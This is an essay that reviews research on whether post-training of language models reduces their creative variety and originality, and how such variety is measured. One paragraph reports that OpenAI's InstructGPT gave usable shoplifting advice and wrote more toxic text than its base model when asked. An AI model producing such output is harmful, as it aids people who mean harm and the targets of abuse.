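# Whether AI developers should accept a creative cost for alignment or make base models safe by other means

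## What the question asks

A large language model is a program that produces text. Companies build assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude in two phases. In pretraining, a developer trains a model to predict the text of a very large collection of documents, which produces a base model. In post-training, the developer turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. Several research groups have found that the assistant writes less varied and less original text than its base model. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) compares the two on open-ended user requests for one small open model, the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. The base version was 3.15 times more diverse, while the post-trained version scored 5.95 times higher for quality. The quality scores came from a reward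 model, a program that predicts which answers people will like, so they measure something close to what post-training aims to improve.

The dispute is over whether developers should accept this creative loss to get a safe assistant, or try to make the model safe by other means and keep more of what the base model can do. The choice needs to be stated carefully because post-training does several jobs at once, and only some of them concern safety.

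### From base model to assistant

During pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) at each position in a document. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. A program generates text by drawing a token from those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. The output is one of many ways a document might continue, and the training documents include lectures, quarrels, poems and abuse. Nothing in the objective refers to usefulness, truth or harm. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which presented OpenAI's InstructGPT models, calls the objective "misaligned" because predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

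*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that newer base models such as Llama and Mistral may have learned partly from the output of other language models. It suggests that davinci-002, an older OpenAI base model, is free of this influence. If a recent base model already writes somewhat like an assistant, comparing it with its tuned version will understate the effect of tuning.

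InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its base model GPT-3, shows the classic sequence of post-training. It began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT): contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them, on about 13,000 prompts in all. Preference tuning came next. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same request, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model that predicts which of two answers a contractor would prefer. Reinforcement learning then shifted the language model towards answers with high predicted scores. The name for this procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, writes the goal as

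$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\,r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

where x is the request, y an answer, r its reward, π the model in training and π_ref a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage. The second term penalises drift away from the reference model, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Without that term the best possible solution, as *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) points out, is to put all the probability on the highest-scoring answer. With it, the optimum multiplies each answer's earlier probability by e^(r/β) and rescales. Suppose the earlier model wrote two poems equally often, and the reward model scores one of them a single point higher. At β = 1 the favoured poem ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other. At β = 0.1 it ends up about 22,000 times as likely. Real training only approaches this optimum, but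 it pushes in the same direction.

A later method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), drops the separate reward model and trains directly on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. In mathematics and programming, developers often don't need raters, because a program can check whether the final answer is right or the code passes its tests. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm common in this kind of reinforcement learning, samples a group of answers to one request and, in Song's account, makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

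Safety tuning is the part of training that aims to make a model refuse or soften harmful output. It usually uses the same algorithms as the rest of training. For example, a developer can add refusals to the supervised fine-tuning examples or tell raters to rank dangerous answers low. This overlap is one reason the effects of safety tuning are hard to separate from those of other training.

Post-training also took little computation, at least at first. Ouyang and colleagues report 4.9 petaflop/s-days for the SFT stage of their largest model and 60 for the reinforcement learning, against 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. The total is under 2% of the pretraining figure, though it dates from before long reinforcement-learning runs on checkable problems became common. It still explains why developers first turned to tuning when they wanted different behaviour, since changing pretraining means repeating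 the stage that used the most computation.

A base model treats a request for a short poem as the opening of a document, and the most likely next lines may not be a poem. When OpenAI's researchers asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, it continued with three more writing assignments, as a page of classroom exercises might, while InstructGPT wrote the story. A capable base model often does produce the poem, but it reads differently from a tuned model's. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked a base Llama 3.1 model and tuned versions of it for four lines about coffee. One base-model poem begins "Adenosine wrapped in caffeine" and ends "Kicked inside my synapses; wake up brain!" A poem from a version tuned with Tulu 3, an openly published recipe, starts "Rich aroma fills the air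 / As morning dawns, with coffee's care". The poem from Meta's own tuned version also opens with the aroma and goes on to mention the morning. These poems come from a contest in which people ranked them, and they illustrate the difference but don't measure it.

### Three things called alignment

West and Potts call all their tuned models "aligned". One had only SFT, one had DPO, and two had full recipes that combine several stages. The field ordinarily uses the word this way, so a finding about aligned models is a finding about post-training, which includes safety tuning. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, divided alignment into "helpful, honest, and harmless" and warned that these criteria conflict, most plainly when a user wants help with something harmful. For the question of creative cost,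 it is more useful to divide alignment into following instructions, pleasing raters and avoiding harm.

A model that follows instructions writes the frog story instead of the three extra assignments. Pleasing raters is different, because it means choosing among answers that all do the task. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could predict it accurately and listed the factors involved, although the pumpkin would very likely explode. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that such hedging arose because they had told their contractors to reward humility about uncertain claims. The model had acquired the raters' taste for hedging, which made nobody safer.

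A model can get much better at following instructions and earning high ratings while becoming more dangerous in the hands of someone who means harm. OpenAI's researchers asked GPT-3 and InstructGPT how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. GPT-3 responded with a list of similar questions, including how to get away with murder, while InstructGPT, the tuned model, gave usable advice on shoplifting. The researchers had prioritized helpfulness in training and left refusals for later work. When they told both models to be toxic, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's.

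Whether developers should accept a loss of creativity for alignment depends on what causes the loss. If it comes from learning to follow instructions, anyone who wants a convenient assistant has to accept it or find another way to build one, and safety has little to do with it. If it comes from the raters' taste, a developer might recover the lost creativity by changing the raters or the objective, while leaving the refusals alone. Developers trade creativity for safety only to the extent that training against harmful output narrows what the model writes. Papers disagree about the cause. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which diversity held up through SFT and fell after RLHF, whereas *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) attributes the collapse to the composition of post-training data. Even firm evidence that RLHF is responsible wouldn't show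 whether safety training is, since the same raters may be judging both how appealing a response is and how harmful it is.

### The alignment tax

Both defenders and critics of the creative cost often call it an "alignment tax". Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the phrase to an August 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, who credited the idea to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. EA Forum's *alignment tax* defines it broadly as the extra cost of making an AI system aligned, compared with an unaligned one. *Code Red! On the Harmfulness of Applying Off-the-shelf Large Language Models* (2025) divides that cost into lost performance, extra development work and later release. Lost creativity is a form of lost performance, but the other two also matter because a method that preserves a model's range may require more money or time.

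Askell and colleagues were measuring a tax of this kind in 2021, but the InstructGPT work attached the term to RLHF. After preference tuning, the model did worse than GPT-3 on two tests of reading comprehension, one of choosing how a passage continues, and one of French-to-English translation. OpenAI's team reversed most of the decline by mixing some of the original pretraining objective into the reinforcement learning. The resulting model beat GPT-3 on the continuation test but still trailed it on the others. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) explains the team's concern that fewer people will adopt alignment techniques if they make models worse at tasks people care about. A large tax is therefore also a safety problem, because it gives an advantage to developers who skip alignment.

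Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF was a low-tax technique. They measured contractors' ratings, truthfulness, toxicity, bias and performance on standard benchmarks, but not how much repeated answers to the same request differed. Open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57% of the requests in their data, and they could have missed a large loss of variety in the answers to those requests.

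The creative cost began to show up in November 2022, when the AI safety company Conjecture published a post on "mode collapse" in OpenAI's text-davinci-002. Mode collapse is the tendency of a tuned model to concentrate its probability on a few answers. The post's title originally blamed RLHF, but *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) now opens with a correction. Several credible sources had said that OpenAI did not train the model with RLHF. OpenAI had used a related method on the same human feedback data. The observations stood, but the episode shows how readily people blame a training stage they have not isolated. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) later described RLHF as turning a model that predicts text into one that acts towards goals, with a partial loss of predictive ability, and West and Potts extended the criticism to tasks involving random numbers, games and poetry.

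The word "tax", once used for lower benchmark scores, is now also used for lost creative range. It implies that the loss brings some benefit. In the InstructGPT case, the benefit was mainly a model that did as users asked. Calling the creative loss a tax tends to presume that it brings safety, but whether it does, or brings convenience and agreeable prose instead, is a separate question.

### Two readings of "improve base models instead"

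The proposal to improve base models can mean making them safe. A developer would change what goes into pretraining, for instance by removing dangerous documents, so that tuning has less to suppress.

Making base models safe by other means can also include making them better and easier to use as they are. Askell and colleagues tried this by placing a 4,600-word prompt before the user's input. The prompt contained fourteen invented conversations with a polite and accurate assistant, and the base model continued in the same manner. None of the conversations contained a refusal, yet the models still often avoided harmful behaviour. On two programming tests, the prompt lowered the scores of small models and raised those of the largest, which had 13 and 52 billion parameters. On a word-prediction test, it slightly lowered scores for models of every size. The researchers did not expect prompting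 alone to produce a fully aligned system, and they did not test for originality.

These two aims can conflict. Without any prompt or tuning, the models' output became steadily more toxic as their size increased, so a base model that is better at predicting text may also be better at producing toxic text. Even if base models are better writers, that leaves open how the public could use one safely. West and Potts support releasing only safe systems to the general public, but claim that current alignment techniques may erode useful abilities that the base models had.

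Christiano distinguished two responses to an alignment tax, paying it and reducing it. Applied to creative range, they give a developer four options, which can be combined:

- Accept the cost, and treat some loss of creative range as a fair price for assistants that are useful and safe.
- Build safety into pretraining, by changing the data or the objective so that the base model itself is less likely to produce harmful text.
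- Put safeguards around a base model, leaving its weights alone and relying on prompts, filters, monitoring and limits on access.
- Change the tuning so that it costs less, for example by rewarding good answers that are also rare.

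## What creative capability means and how it is measured

Critics of post-training say it makes models less creative, and some of its defenders reply that tuned models write better stories. Both can be right, because people in this dispute use one word for four properties:

- the originality of a single work, or how far it departs from what already exists;
- the quality of a single work;
- the variety across many works that a model writes in answer to the same request;
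- the freedom to treat dark or adult subjects, such as cruelty, suicide or sex.

Psychologists mostly call a product creative if it is both new and valuable, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023). Requiring value excludes what Kant called "original nonsense". Philosophers disagree about the details. Margaret Boden adds that a creative product must be surprising, and she counts ideas that are new to their creator even if someone else had them earlier. Maria Kronfeldner explains that Newton's calculus would be creative even if Leibniz had invented it first, because Newton didn't copy it. Copying is harder to rule out with a language model, since a fine phrase may already be in the training text.

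Variety is a property of a set of works, so a reader can't tell from one poem whether the model would write the same poem for the next person who asks. Dhingra (2026) argues in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* that the value of variety depends on the task. People want different answers when they brainstorm but the same answer when they ask for the capital of France, and developers want that same model to follow its safety rules however a user words the request.

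Freedom of subject determines which works a model will attempt. A model might write superbly about gardens but refuse to write about murder. Philosophers usually use "dark creativity" to mean harmful inventions, such as a new method of torture, rather than creative work on dark subjects. Berys Gaut holds that such a method can be creative because it is good of its kind, even though it isn't good. For AI safety, the useful distinction is between a story about a poisoner and a workable new poison. Developers have an obvious reason to stop a model from designing the poison, but there is a creative loss if their training also stops it from writing the story.

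### Three hard cases

Suppose a model writes one excellent, original story and repeats it word for word whenever anyone asks for a story. A reader who asks once has no complaint, but a novelist who wants ten openings to choose from gets only one, and a class of thirty pupils all get the same story. This model would rank first on tests that grade one story at a time.

A model that emits random words has the opposite profile. Nearly all its outputs are new and they all differ from each other, but none are useful. It would score highest on any measure that only counts differences, so a fall in raw diversity after tuning is not by itself evidence of lost creative capability. Some of a base model's variety is also useless, as when GPT-3 answered the request for a frog story with more writing assignments.

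Fair randomness, the ability to match a given set of probabilities, is harder to classify. It is useful in games and simulations, and West and Potts tested it alongside poetry, but it is different from variety, originality and quality. A fair random-number generator asked ten times for a number from 1 to 10 will give about 6.5 different numbers on average. A program that counts from 1 to 10 gives all ten, so it has more variety but no randomness. Neither program produces anything original or good. A model that nearly always picks 7 when asked for a random number has probably had its probabilities narrowed. The same narrowing may affect the plots of its stories, but the plots would have to be tested separately.

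### Counting word sequences

The measures that need the least computation count n-grams, which are sequences of n words. A typical one divides the number of different n-grams in a set of texts by the total number. Rewording raises the score, so two stories with the same plot and different vocabulary look diverse. Scores can also bunch near the maximum. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, applied a four-word version to stories from base and tuned models. Every model scored between 96 and 100 out of 100, and the tuned models scored slightly higher than the base models. When an AI judge compared the themes of the same stories, it found the base models far more diverse.

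Researchers also use n-grams to estimate originality by measuring how rare a phrase is in the model's training text. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared this measure with the judgement of 26 professional writers. The writers read short passages of fiction, half from the *New Yorker* and half by the open models OLMo and OLMo 2, and marked whether selected expressions made sense, fitted the context and seemed novel. An expression counted as creative if it met all three conditions. Rarer phrases were more likely to be creative, but the writers rated the rarest quarter as not creative about 91% of the time. They marked expressions as novel in only 7% of ratings overall, so the 91% mainly shows that rarity is a poor way to pick out creative phrases.

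The measure also misses good writing made of ordinary words. One writer praised "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", although its word sequences are common. GPT-5's phrase "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs" was very rare but did not fit its context. In the two OLMo models, rarer phrases were less likely to fit their context, a pattern that human writing did not show. Pushing a model towards unusual wording may therefore produce more nonsense as well as more originality.

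### Comparing embeddings

Most studies use embeddings to compare meanings. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts on related subjects get similar lists. Researchers then calculate the cosine similarity of two lists, which is 1 when the lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction. A low average similarity across a model's answers counts as high diversity.

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, show that embedding similarity can miss differences in both meaning and form. In one example, two models explain what a linear graph is. Their definitions contradict each other and one answer is several times longer, yet the embedding similarity is 0.852. Human raters gave the pair 3 out of 5 for similarity of meaning and 1 out of 5 for similarity of form. Across 90 pairs of answers, embedding similarity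 correlated at 0.417 with the raters' scores for meaning. Matching the answers sentence by sentence, with the same embedding model, raised this to 0.606. The correlation with scores for form was 0.140, which was not statistically significant.

Qiu and colleagues then compared 18 models on 25 measures, covering meaning, vocabulary, grammar, layout and style. Each model answered 279 open-ended prompts at least 30 times. For each measure they calculated

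$$N=\frac{D_{\text{random}}-D_{\text{inter}}}{D_{\text{random}}-D_{\text{intra}}}$$

where D_intra is the average distance between two answers by one model to the same prompt, D_inter the distance between answers by different models, and D_random the distance between answers picked at random from all prompts and models. If N is 1, another model's answer is no further away than a second answer from the same model. If N is 0, it is as far away as a random text. Embedding distances were 0.101, 0.176 and 0.895 respectively, which gives an N of 0.905, the highest of all the measures. Sentence matching gave 0.805. A measure of shared word sequences gave only 0.341, and the use of stock closing lines such as "I hope this helps" gave 0.101.

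The models' outputs had similar content but different wording. This contradicts the stronger claim that all models now write alike, but the similarity in content is still a problem for anyone who wants new plots. Some of the sharpest remaining differences were in greetings, sign-offs and headers, which have little to do with creativity.

Qiu and colleagues studied how variety changed over time by comparing releases from 2024 to 2026 in five model families. The distance between a model's own responses changed significantly on 22 measures, and on 17 of them the model became more repetitive. The distance between different models changed significantly on 21, and on 14 of them the models grew further apart. The models were mostly small, all were tuned, and their sizes and designs changed between releases, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of post-training. The researchers also followed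 two open training recipes, Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, stage by stage. The embedding distance between the two models fell from 0.252 after SFT to 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after reinforcement learning. Many of their distinctive habits of layout and greeting appeared during SFT.

Length can distort embedding measures too. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to different lengths. As the cut-off rose from 10 words to 150, average similarity rose from 0.904 to 0.968 with one embedding model and from 0.452 to 0.612 with another, but hardly changed with a third. Liu had earlier reported that conservative commenters became more alike after late 2022. Liu and Shu reproduced 81% of the conservative-liberal gap behind that finding by replacing each comment with a random one of about the same length. A tuned model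 that writes longer answers than its base model could look repetitive for the same reason, so a fair comparison has to control for length.

### Asking people, or asking a model

Human judgement comes closest to what people mean by creativity. One established method, the Consensual Assessment Technique, combines the judgements of several experts. In 2024, Chakrabarty and colleagues designed another, in which creative-writing experts apply fourteen yes-or-no tests to each story. *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-judge for Personalized Creative Judgment* (2025) reports that in a trial with 48 stories, language models passed these tests three to ten times less often than human writers.

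Expert reading is slow and expensive. Experts also usually judge one story at a time, so they would not notice if a model kept writing the same excellent story. A single overall score can also hide a conflict between criteria, so it matters that West and Potts separated originality from pleasantness.

Many researchers save money by having another language model grade the writing. The results are poor on whole stories. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) found a correlation of 0.159 between an AI judge's scores and those of human reviewers. The judge accepted three of the 150 pieces in the paper's creative set as both logical and original. In a separate problem-solving test, changing "conventional" to "unconventional" in the question shifted the model's overall preference. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared human and AI ratings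 of human-written stories on eleven qualities. The rank correlation was above 0.30 only for elaboration, and it was 0.01 for surprise. AI judges may do better with short phrases. Saakyan and colleagues found that, on writing from outside their own study, a model's novelty ratings matched expert preferences better than n-gram rarity did.

### Counting only the good answers

None of these measures deals with both the random-word model and the model with one perfect story. Shypula and colleagues tried to do so with effective semantic diversity, which counts differences only among answers that pass a test of quality. For a set P of K answers to one prompt, the score is

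$$\text{Div}(P)=\frac{\left|\{S(g): g\in P,\ V(g)=1\}\right|}{K}$$

V(g) is 1 if answer g is valid and 0 otherwise, and S(g) is the answer's meaning. The score is the number of different meanings among the valid answers divided by the number of all answers, including invalid ones.

If we take 20 samples from each of two models and the base model gives 4 valid answers, all different, its score is 4/20, or 0.20. If the tuned model gives 18 valid answers, but only 9 different ones, its score is 9/20, or 0.45. The tuned model scores higher even though half of its valid answers are repeats and none of the base model's are. The random-word model would score 0, and the model with one perfect story would score 0.05.

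Whether 0.45 is better than 0.20 depends on who sorts the answers. Someone who has to read all 20 is better off with the tuned model. If a program can easily discard the bad answers, a developer could draw 200 samples from the base model. At the same rate, these would contain 40 different valid answers, though repeats would likely reduce that number. The tuned model might produce few new answers after the first dozen. A ranking at one sample size may therefore not hold at another. Shypula and colleagues note that if a model can produce only a finite number of different answers, its score falls towards zero as the number of samples grows.

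An apparent gain in diversity can also nearly disappear when low-quality outputs are excluded. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) compares ways of varying the standing instructions given to a model. Between two of its set-ups, embedding diversity rose from 0.202 to 0.251, but the share of outputs with an acceptable quality score fell from 73% to 63%. Diversity among the acceptable outputs rose only from 0.109 to 0.112.

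Shypula and colleagues began with programs, because a computer can check them without a judge. They took 108 problems from programming competitions and removed the task, leaving a description of the input and an empty function for the model to complete as it liked. Each model wrote 32 programs per problem. A program counted as valid if it ran on every test input without an error and returned a result. Two programs counted as having the same meaning if they gave the same results on every test input.

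For fiction they used 100 prompts from WritingPrompts, a public collection. Stories don't have outputs to compare, so a commercial model, GPT-4.1 mini, scored each story for quality and each pair for similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1. The contribution of a pair was

$$d(g,g')=V(g)\times V(g')\times\left(1-\text{Sim}(g,g')\right)$$

and the final score averaged this over a sample of pairs.

The models were versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, tuned either by Meta or with the open Tülu recipes. The base models usually produced more varied output when quality was ignored. When quality was taken into account, the paper reports, tuned models beat base models on both programs and stories, and preference-tuned models beat those with SFT alone. The advantage over SFT was clearest for programs after reinforcement learning, while DPO alone made no significant difference for programs. The preference-tuned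 models' valid programs were more repetitive than the SFT models', but the preference-tuned models still scored higher because many more of their programs were valid.

For stories, preference tuning looks worse in the raw scores than in that summary. The table gives scores out of 100 for Llama 3.1 when prompted without examples. Raw variety is the AI judge's variety score before quality is factored in.

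| Version | Quality, 8B | Raw variety, 8B | Effective diversity, 8B | Quality, 70B | Raw variety, 70B | Effective diversity, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 32.2 | 69.7 | 9.9 | 56.1 | 59.9 | 18.0 |
| Tülu 3, SFT only | 58.6 | 60.2 | 19.8 | 68.3 | 56.8 | 22.8 |
| Tülu 3, SFT and DPO | 88.8 | 30.7 | 18.1 | 90.2 | 24.9 | 17.9 |
| Tülu 3, with reinforcement learning | 90.7 | 24.8 | 19.0 | 92.0 | 21.2 | 16.0 |
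| Meta's own tuned version | 37.3 | 47.9 | 6.0 | 69.4 | 29.1 | 11.3 |

At both sizes, the model with SFT alone has the highest effective diversity. Preference tuning raised quality substantially but cut raw variety by half or more, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Across all the prompt formats and both generations of Tülu, preference-tuned models beat their base models in 19 of 21 comparisons but beat their SFT counterparts in only 10 of 21. These scores are hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that preference tuning has a clear advantage over SFT in fiction.

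Meta's own tuned models did worse than their base models in 10 of 12 comparisons. Eight of the 12 used prompts with worked examples, and in those the tuned models' quality scores dropped sharply, perhaps because the format didn't suit them. Without examples, the two Llama 3.1 base models still did clearly better than their tuned versions, while the two Llama 2 base models did slightly worse.

The scores also depend on model size. The 8B base model scored about half as much as the tuned Tülu models, while the 70B base model roughly matched the preference-tuned ones. A better base model passes the quality test more often, so its score is closer to those of tuned models. All these models are now old, and a current base model might compare differently.

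The results for fiction also depend on how the AI judge scores quality. In a smaller follow-up with ten story prompts, the judge scored each story out of ten on six criteria: readability, relevance to the prompt, narrative technique, presentation, plot logic and originality. Plot logic included a hook, a conflict, rising and falling action and a resolution. Suppose a conventional story gets 3 for originality and 9 for everything else. It scores 48 out of 60, or 0.80. A strange, plotless piece that gets 9 for originality and 4 for everything else scores 29, or 0.48. Two conventional stories can score at most 0.64 as a pair and two strange ones 0.23, so the strange pair would have to differ almost three times as much to score the same. Raters' taste shaped the tuned models, so an AI judge whose scores reflect similar taste will tend to favour them. The researchers warn that AI scores are harder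 to interpret than program tests and may be open to gaming.

Shypula and colleagues' test barely measures freedom of subject, because they chose 100 story prompts that avoided anything that could lead to "sensitive or inappropriate stories". Safety tuning would matter most on the prompts they avoided. Their method could have detected its effect, because a refusal is a very poor story and would lower a model's score. Including prompts about murder, war and abuse might narrow the tuned models' lead or reverse it.

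## What post-training does to creative writing

Researchers first found that tuning narrows a model's output in studies outside literature. According to *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), Kirk and colleagues found in 2024 that RLHF left a model's answers less varied than SFT did, and Murthy and colleagues found in 2025 that aligned models had less conceptual diversity than their base counterparts. Behnam Mohammadi's *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (2024) found that the chat version of Llama 2 spread its probability over fewer next tokens than the base model and kept returning to the same few answers. Later studies tested poems and stories, and some followed a single model through each stage of its training.

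### Random numbers, games and poems

West and Potts chose tasks that reward unpredictable answers. They compared the Llama 3.1 base model with four tuned versions, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. In the simplest test, they asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 answers. The base models came fairly close to an even spread. All the tuned models favoured 7, and Llama-Instruct, Meta's tuned version, gave it most of the time. By a standard measure, the tuned models were at least roughly ten times as far from an even spread as the base models. But 7 was also the base models' most common answer, so tuning enlarged an existing bias. People asked for a random number also tend to pick 7.

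When West and Potts asked models for ten numbers at once, the results were more mixed. At 70 billion parameters, the three versions tuned with Tulu recipes used the numbers more evenly than the base model did, but they did so by avoiding repeats. The tuned models most often gave ten different numbers, which a fair generator would do about once in 650 tries. The base model's lists most often contained three repeats, as a fair generator's would.

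Predictability is a disadvantage in games. West and Potts had each model play 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors against a program that used the model's probabilities to counter its most likely move every round. They also tested a version of hide-and-seek in which the program searched the most likely hiding place. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost. A perfectly random player would score 0 at rock-paper-scissors and 71.4 at hide-and-seek.

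| Version | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | -21.6 | -15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, SFT | -25.4 | -21.3 | -18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, DPO | -34.9 | -34.0 | -50.0 | -30.2 |
| Tulu, full recipe | -40.1 | -33.6 | -55.2 | -33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | -36.9 | -50.1 | -13.0 | -38.0 |

The base models did best in all four columns, though they were still well short of random play. SFT hurt performance only a little at rock-paper-scissors, but at hide-and-seek it accounted for more than half of the drop from the base model to the full Tulu recipe. These games don't test creative writing, and a developer who needs random moves can generate them with a few lines of code. West and Potts add that losing the ability to play unpredictably may even be good for safety, because unpredictable strategies are most useful in competitive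 and possibly deceptive settings.

The poetry test compared the 70B base model, the full Tulu version and Llama-Instruct. Each model wrote four-line poems about coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones, and five poems per model were selected on each subject. Crowdworkers compared the poems in pairs and, in separate tasks, picked the more original, the more pleasant, or the one they preferred. This made twelve contests of fifteen poems each, with 720 comparisons in all.

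The base model's poems won all four contests for originality, one for preference, and none for pleasantness. They were the least preferred overall, with a median rank of 10.5 out of 15. Preference correlated weakly with pleasantness (average rank correlation 0.34) and hardly at all with originality (-0.08).

If the three models had been equally likely to win each contest, the base model would have won the originality prize in every contest about once in 81 tries, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the sample is very small. Each poem appeared in eight comparisons on average, and all the poems were four lines long and on everyday subjects. The contests also rewarded only the single best poem, so the results are weak evidence about the typical poem.

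### Continuing published stories

Li and colleagues studied longer fiction using four checkpoints of OLMo 32B, an open model: the base model, the model after SFT, the model after DPO, and the final model after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. They used each checkpoint to continue stories by human writers. The main set was 3,023 stories that the *New Yorker* published between 1945 and 2019. A second set had 230 stories written by recruited writers in workshops, and a third had 100 from StoryStar, a self-publishing site. The researchers cut each story off after 40, 60, 80 or 90% of its length, generated five continuations from each checkpoint, and compared them with what the author had written.

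One of their measures concerns how evenly a story moves from subject to subject. The distance between the embeddings of neighbouring sentences gives the size of each jump in theme. The score is the coefficient of variation of those jumps:

$$\text{CV}=\frac{\text{standard deviation of the jumps}}{\text{mean of the jumps}}$$

A story scores high if it lingers on one subject and then breaks off abruptly, and 0 if every sentence moves on by the same amount.

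For the *New Yorker* stories, the human-written text averaged 0.105. The base model was 8.0% below that, the SFT model 15.1% below, and the last two checkpoints 22.2% below. The final model's jumps were more alike in size than the human writers' but slightly larger on average, 1.167 against 1.133, so it wasn't staying on one subject. When Li and colleagues shuffled the sentences within each text, the human score fell by 0.023 and the final model's by only 0.005. This suggests that the human unevenness comes from how writers order their sentences, and that little of this ordering remains in the tuned model.

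On these figures, more than a third of the final model's shortfall against human writers is already present in the base model, before any tuning. But the base model received only the opening of the story, while the tuned checkpoints also received an instruction to continue it. The base model's continuations also averaged only 6.2 sentences, compared with 54.7 for the human text and about 42 for the final model, so its score is based on only a few jumps.

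In a control experiment, the researchers gave the base model the same instruction as the other models, but as plain text. Its score on the *New Yorker* stories rose from 0.093 to 0.100, compared with 0.101 for the matched human stories. On the other two sets, it equalled or slightly exceeded the human score. The SFT model scored 0.086 on the *New Yorker* stories and the final model 0.079. When the models receive the same instruction, nearly all of the loss on this measure appears after pretraining.

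The base model does less well on emotion. A classifier gave every sentence one emotion label, and the table shows the percentage of sentences in each of five groups for the *New Yorker* stories. "Conflict" covers anger, annoyance, disapproval and disgust.

| Writer | Conflict | Surprise or curiosity | Fear or nervousness | Sadness or loss | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 20.0 | 21.0 | 8.0 | 8.6 | 28.7 |
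| Base | 46.7 | 32.5 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 13.2 |
| After SFT | 10.6 | 26.0 | 8.6 | 9.0 | 35.0 |
| After DPO | 8.4 | 13.6 | 10.2 | 11.0 | 43.1 |
| Final model | 7.7 | 13.0 | 10.3 | 10.9 | 45.1 |

Li and colleagues write that the final model ends up further from human writers than the base model was on conflict, surprise and neutral narration. Their figures support this only for neutral narration, and only by a small margin. On conflict, the base model is 26.7 points above the human writers and the final model is 12.3 points below them. The SFT model comes closest to the human writers on all three. In a further check on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, tuning lowered the combined share of conflict and surprise from 67.6% to 38.9%, compared with 41.0% for human writers. Calling that change a loss seems wrong, since tuning brought the model much nearer to professional fiction.

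The final model's fiction contains slightly more fear and sadness than the human writers' does. It is calmer because it contains less anger and surprise, which isn't what one would expect if the model were avoiding everything unpleasant. The measured share of each emotion is approximate because the classifier makes many mistakes.

Li and colleagues also measured style, using embeddings designed to ignore content. Their most direct measure of variety compared the five continuations that each checkpoint wrote for the same opening. The variance in style among these was 0.83 times the base model's after SFT, 0.37 times after DPO and 0.43 times at the end of post-training. The comparison with the base model is uncertain because its instructions and output lengths were different. The fall from SFT to DPO is more reliable because those two checkpoints received the same instruction and wrote continuations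 of more similar length. Shypula and colleagues' story scores for Tülu models showed the same pattern.

The final model also wrote in much the same style regardless of who wrote the opening. On the researchers' measure, the greatest distance in style between two of the human collections was 0.61, compared with 0.01 between the final model's continuations of those collections. The shared style was closer to the workshop and StoryStar stories than to the *New Yorker*. A novelist who wants the model to finish a chapter in the same voice would notice the difference in style sooner than any change in the pacing of themes.

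No readers took part in the study, and Li and colleagues make no claim about which stories are better.

### Whether models tell the same stories

A model could lose variety of style and still invent different plots. Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, tested plots directly. For each of 44 prompts from the Reddit forum WritingPrompts, they collected two human stories and had ten tuned models write two stories each. The models ranged from 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 3 to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. A judge then read a reference story and decided which of two others had the more similar narrative. Comparing stories this way is easier for judges than scoring creativity on a scale.

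Two people judged each of 100 of these sets of three, and they agreed 86% of the time. When the reference came from a model, they chose a story by a different model over a human story in 91.1% of judgements. An automatic method, which agreed with the human judges 82% of the time, was then applied to all 53,240 combinations. When the reference was a human story, it picked the other human story over a model's story only 30.8% of the time. For most of the larger models, it picked a second story by the same model 80 to 90% of the time.

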